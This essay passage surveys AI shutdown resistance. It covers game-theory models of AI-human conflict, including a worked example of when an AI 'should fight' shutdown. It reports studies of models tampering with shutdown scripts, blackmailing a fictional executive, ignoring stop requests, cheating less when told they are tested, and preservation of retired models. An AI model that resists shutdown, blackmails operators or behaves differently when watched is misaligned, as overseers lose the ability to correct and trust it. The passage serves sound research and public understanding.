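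Thorstad also objects to how much agents would lose under Thornley's proposed remedy, training them to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent might prefer five facts to four in a long life, but it would have no preference between a long life and a short one, and so no reason to give anything up for more time. Thorstad considers a version that Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others tested in 2026 in simple grid games, where agents collect coins and can press a button to make the game longer. In his example, the game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent extends the game and collects both coins. The specially trained agent chooses at random between the two lengths, so about half the time it gets only what it can reach in two moves. It would do the same if the longer game offered a thousand coins, so the loss has no upper limit.

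Thorstad calls this a "safety tax". Cullen and colleagues know about it and to some extent intend it, since they want to avoid agents that would do anything for a thousand more coins. Whether the tax is justified depends on how likely agents would be to resist shutdown without it.

### What panic changes

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers the humans' decision as well as the machine's. The AI in its scenario has goals somewhat different from its owner's, can anticipate what people will do, and is strong enough to have some chance against them. The company that owns it has a strong incentive to replace it, because an AI that shares 40% of the company's goals is worth much less than one that shares 80%. The law lets the company replace it, and the government would probably help if the AI resisted.

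In their model, each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Shutting the AI down or retraining it counts as a human attack, so what the company sees as routine maintenance can mean total defeat for the AI's goals. If both sides keep the peace, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if they had kept the peace. Both also have reason to aim for permanent victory. An AI that killed one chief executive to avoid a shutdown would face reprisals from everyone else, and people who disabled an AI only temporarily would have to expect it to return.

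Panic makes no difference in this version, because a side does better by attacking even if the other is certain to stay peaceful. Salib and Goldstein chose these payoffs partly because they produce the hardest case to solve, and they assume that attackers have the advantage over defenders. As an alternative, they mention the assurance game, in which peace is the best outcome for both sides and attacking makes sense only for a side that expects the other to attack. That game may fit better if a war would wreck the power stations and data centres the AI runs on. In it, fear can start a fight that neither side wanted.

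Suppose, for illustration, that an AI values continued operation at 100 and shutdown at 0. If it fights to prevent shutdown, it has a 30% chance of winning, and winning is worth only 60 because of the damage from the fight, so fighting is worth 18. If it waits and thinks there is a 50% chance that people will shut it down, waiting is worth 50, so it should wait. Fighting is better only if the AI thinks a shutdown is more than 82% likely, because waiting is then worth less than 18.

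Panicking operators can push the AI past that point in one step. A sudden, certain threat leaves the AI with nothing to gain by waiting and no time to try anything short of fighting, such as arguing its case, offering to fix the fault, or finding out that the alarm was false. A failed attempt is especially dangerous because the AI learns what its operators intend and that they will probably try again. If the operators cut the power before the AI can react, it has no decision to make. The worst case is a threat that the AI discovers while it can still act. Skynet is in that position when its operators panic, because it still controls the missiles.

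Panic also weakens a robot's reason to defer in the off-switch game, because frightened people make more mistakes. A robot that could tell its operators were panicking would learn less from their decision to switch it off. Thorstad expects an urgent, well-reasoned request to carry more weight than a bare announcement of shutdown.

Whether the AI should fight also depends on its chance of winning. If that chance rises from 30% to 90% in the invented example, the AI should fight once it thinks a shutdown is more than 46% likely. If the chance drops to 5%, fighting is worth 3, and the AI should wait unless it thinks a shutdown is more than 97% likely. With no chance of winning, it never gains by fighting, however certain the shutdown. Salib and Goldstein exclude weak systems from their model for this reason, and cite GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, as a system that people could turn off instantly.

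People could also make shutdown less of a loss for the AI by promising to store it and run it again later. If the AI valued that at 30, it would do better to accept even a certain shutdown than to fight for 18. Salib and Goldstein consider a similar idea, a legal right not to be permanently turned off or deleted. In their model, this right can prevent conflict, but only with favourable payoffs, and they doubt that an AI could trust people to honour it as AI grew more powerful. They would rather give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, so that both sides would gain more from years of trade than from winning a war.

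## What real models do when told they will be shut down

Researchers have tested real models in a situation similar to the coffee robot's. They give a model a task, tell it partway through that it will be shut down, and record what it does next. Some models have interfered with the shutdown so they could finish the task, though clear enough orders have usually stopped them from interfering.

### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

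The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Each model worked through a list of simple maths problems, running a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, it received a message saying that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Some models did this by interfering with the script.

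Thorstad reports how often the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in Palisade's tests. With no instruction to allow the shutdown, they resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that they should allow it even if it interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. Its rate fell to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

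Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, even though this set of standing instructions from the developer usually carries more weight than a user's message. The highest rate of interference they report despite an explicit instruction not to interfere is 97%, so a developer can't rely on one standing rule to prevent it.

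### Google DeepMind's explanation

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who study the inner workings of models, suspected that the models didn't know which instruction took priority. They rebuilt the test for Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted the model as complying only if its next action was to run the shutdown command. Even saving its answers first counted as a failure, so their rates aren't directly comparable with Palisade's.

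Gemini complied 7% of the time when it had no warning. It complied 84% of the time when told at the start that a shutdown message might appear and that it must comply. It complied every time when told that the shutdown took priority over everything else and that it should keep running the command. It still complied every time when the message added that a newer model would replace it and that its own copy would be wiped. Both clarified versions also worked on o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini. All three models also complied fully under the original instructions if the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers.

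Gemini's written reasoning also suggested this. Whenever it disobeyed after a warning, it wrote that it had to finish the task or at least save its progress. In 89% of these failures, its reasoning also expressed uncertainty about whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. Google DeepMind concluded that the test shows a risk of accidents from unclear instructions and gives little evidence of a drive to survive. The team doesn't claim that its wording would work everywhere, and says the results don't rule out a mild preference for staying on.

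This is a good answer to anyone who sees a will to live in Palisade's results, but a weaker one to the argument about the coffee robot. That robot resists shutdown because it still has coffee to fetch, and Gemini similarly had maths to finish. Palisade's title also gives incomplete tasks as the cause. Ranking the shutdown above the task removes the reason to resist, but somebody has to foresee the conflict and write the ranking down. The ordinary warning was fairly clear, and Gemini still failed to comply in 16% of trials.

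Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations. He gives four reasons not to infer from Palisade's study that future models would keep resisting while causing a catastrophe:

- Nothing serious was at stake in the task, so the study says little about what a model would do if carrying on would cause great harm.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- The problem lay largely with Grok 4, which already had a reputation for safety problems. This is true once the models had been told to allow the shutdown, but not before.
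- Google DeepMind's clearer instructions removed the behaviour.

These are good reasons not to use a maths quiz to predict a disaster. They are less reassuring for a company that wants its software to stop on request, since an agent that keeps working until it finishes can still do ordinary damage.

### The blackmail test

A model can also resist by pressuring the person who plans to switch it off. In May 2025, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 had often turned to blackmail in a fictional test. Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic later gave models from several companies a version of the test. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the setting, an invented company called Summit Bridge where the model monitors email. The model reads that an executive,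 Kyle Johnson, is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4 used the affair to threaten him.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives 96% as the highest blackmail rate for Opus 4. Models from every major developer tested were at least sometimes willing to take harmful actions of this kind, according to passages of Lynch and colleagues' report reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case outside experiments.

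The scenario was highly artificial. The researchers invented the company and the emails, put the threat, the deadline and the means of blackmail into one inbox, and left the model few other ways to respond. Anthropic later said that Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, and did worse things when the test offered no alternative.

In one variant, Lynch and colleagues gave the models no explicit goal and said that the replacement would have the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail, which is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others doubted what the emails said about the replacement. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this came from a desire to survive, how much from bad reasoning and how much from suspicion of the setup.

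The 96% figure is out of date. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in autumn 2025, has blackmailed anyone in this test. That may partly reflect training on similar material. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike the test. Anthropic didn't train later models on those scenarios, but the story of Kyle Johnson has been on the internet since 2025 and may have been in their training data.

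### Newer models and requests they can check

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models in October 2026. Thornley, whose theorems set out the shutdown problem, is a co-author. The researchers took recordings of AI agents doing programming work, cut each one at a random point and inserted one of six requests to stop. Some requests only told the agent to stop, while others mentioned an emergency, a cancelled task or a budget that had nearly run out. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or first use a tool to check that the request came from its operator.

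In 63,000 trials, the agents failed to stop 0.8% of the time on a set of software bugs, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recordings of real developers at work. The researchers also ran the first two sets without the checking tool. In a separate test, they hid fake shutdown requests, which the agent was supposed to ignore, in files and search results it had to read. The table shows the results for the command-line tasks.

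| Model | Failed to stop, with checking tool | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped by a hidden fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

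Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the shutdown requests it couldn't check, but none of those it could. That looks like caution about fakes, and it obeyed only one of the hidden fakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for nearly everybody, which is also a fault if a stranger can halt an agent by hiding a sentence in a spreadsheet. Caution is only a guess at the motive, though, because in 77% of the failures without a tool for checking requests, the agent carried on working without refusing or asking for a delay.

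In 61% of the failures in the developers' recordings, the agent kept going even after the tool had confirmed the request. Kimi K3 confirmed one scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". In another trial, it was told to stop because its budget was nearly gone, and it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Gemini similarly gave unfinished work as its reason to continue in the maths test.

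The difference between Grok 4's 72% and Grok 4.6's 0.4% doesn't show progress, because the two studies measured different things. Palisade's models could tamper with their shutdown mechanism, while Biyani and colleagues recorded only how an agent answered a request. They acknowledge that an agent would get a perfect score if it talked its operator out of ever making the request.

### When a model suspects a test

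Gemini suspected that the shutdown was a puzzle, and such suspicion is a problem for all these experiments. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether models would sabotage safety research, and found that every model could tell the test scenarios from real use when asked. Two recent Claude models attempted no sabotage without prompting, but the institute declined to conclude that they never would.

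Even one sentence about testing can change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told at the start of the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated almost as often with that sentence (53%) as without it (57%). The experiment concerned cheating, so it is not direct evidence about shutdown. It took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative.

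In 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a real choice. The figure for the earlier Opus 5 was 32%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company doesn't estimate whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

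Biyani and colleagues used real developers' sessions partly to make their test harder for models to recognise as a test. Two other AI models scored how much each transcript looked like a test, from 0 to 1. The developers' sessions averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of ordinary use, while the two sets of benchmark tasks scored 0.95 and 0.98.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends counting bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks the setting is simulated. The paper studied a model that had tried to attack real people during a UK AISI hacking test. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. In reruns, it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. On that view, the old blackmail results are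 still evidence, while the absence of bad behaviour is much less informative when a model suspects a test.

Google DeepMind could explain Gemini's behaviour because Gemini wrote its reasoning down. Newer systems may be harder to explain this way. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

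### Whether stories like this one shape the models

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, which almost certainly includes many retellings of *Terminator 2*. If they pick up from such stories how an AI acts when people try to switch it off, the film could be contributing to similar behaviour in real models.

Anthropic thinks fiction of this kind helps explain the blackmail. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". In the more guarded technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say that the model "most likely" got its expectations of AIs from science fiction. They also blame a gap in Anthropic's training, which at the time taught good behaviour almost entirely through chat conversations.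 In their account, a model running an email system fell back on what it had absorbed earlier and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story.

The researchers found some support for this. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training models on invented stories about AIs that behave well also reduced misbehaviour, though none of the stories were aimed at the blackmail scenario. Training on a larger collection that combined such stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

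So good stories seem to help, but it is still a conjecture that bad stories caused the blackmail. These experiments added good stories without removing the bad ones, and a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Other remedies also worked. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Sonnet 4 on conversations in which people ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, with no AI facing shutdown, average misbehaviour across three tests fell from 22% to about 1%. Training on examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios similar to the tests reduced it only to 15%, but it fell further when the examples also explained the ethical reasons.

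A model could also learn to value survival from sources other than science fiction. Fortune (2026) reports that University of California researchers found models acting to preserve other models. The models may be imitating the way people in human writing protect loved ones and even strangers. None of this work isolates the effect of *Terminator 2* or any other single film.

### Keeping the models that Anthropic retires

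Anthropic has also tried to make shutdown less final. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, it promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company. The promise lasts at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it again.

Anthropic lists shutdown avoidance first among its reasons for concern about retiring models. It points to tests in which Claude models facing replacement, with no other recourse, took harmful actions. It also mentions users' attachment to particular models, research on older models and, "most speculatively", the models' own welfare. The company doesn't promise to keep retired models running. It will interview each one and record its preferences, but doesn't commit to acting on them.

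The promise resembles the invented case in which an AI accepts certain shutdown because its owners will store it and run it again later. The promise can only work if a model knows about it, believes it and cares about it. Gemini and the two OpenAI models complied with clear instructions even when told they would be wiped, so fear of deletion didn't drive their resistance in the maths test. That fear could still matter in a scenario like the blackmail test, where the model is threatened with replacement. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the policy, calls it a good precedent but says it probably does little directly.

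Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives 5 January 2026 as the retirement date of Claude Opus 3, the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic had already tried out the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was mostly neutral about its retirement and asked the company to give more help to users who had come to value particular models.
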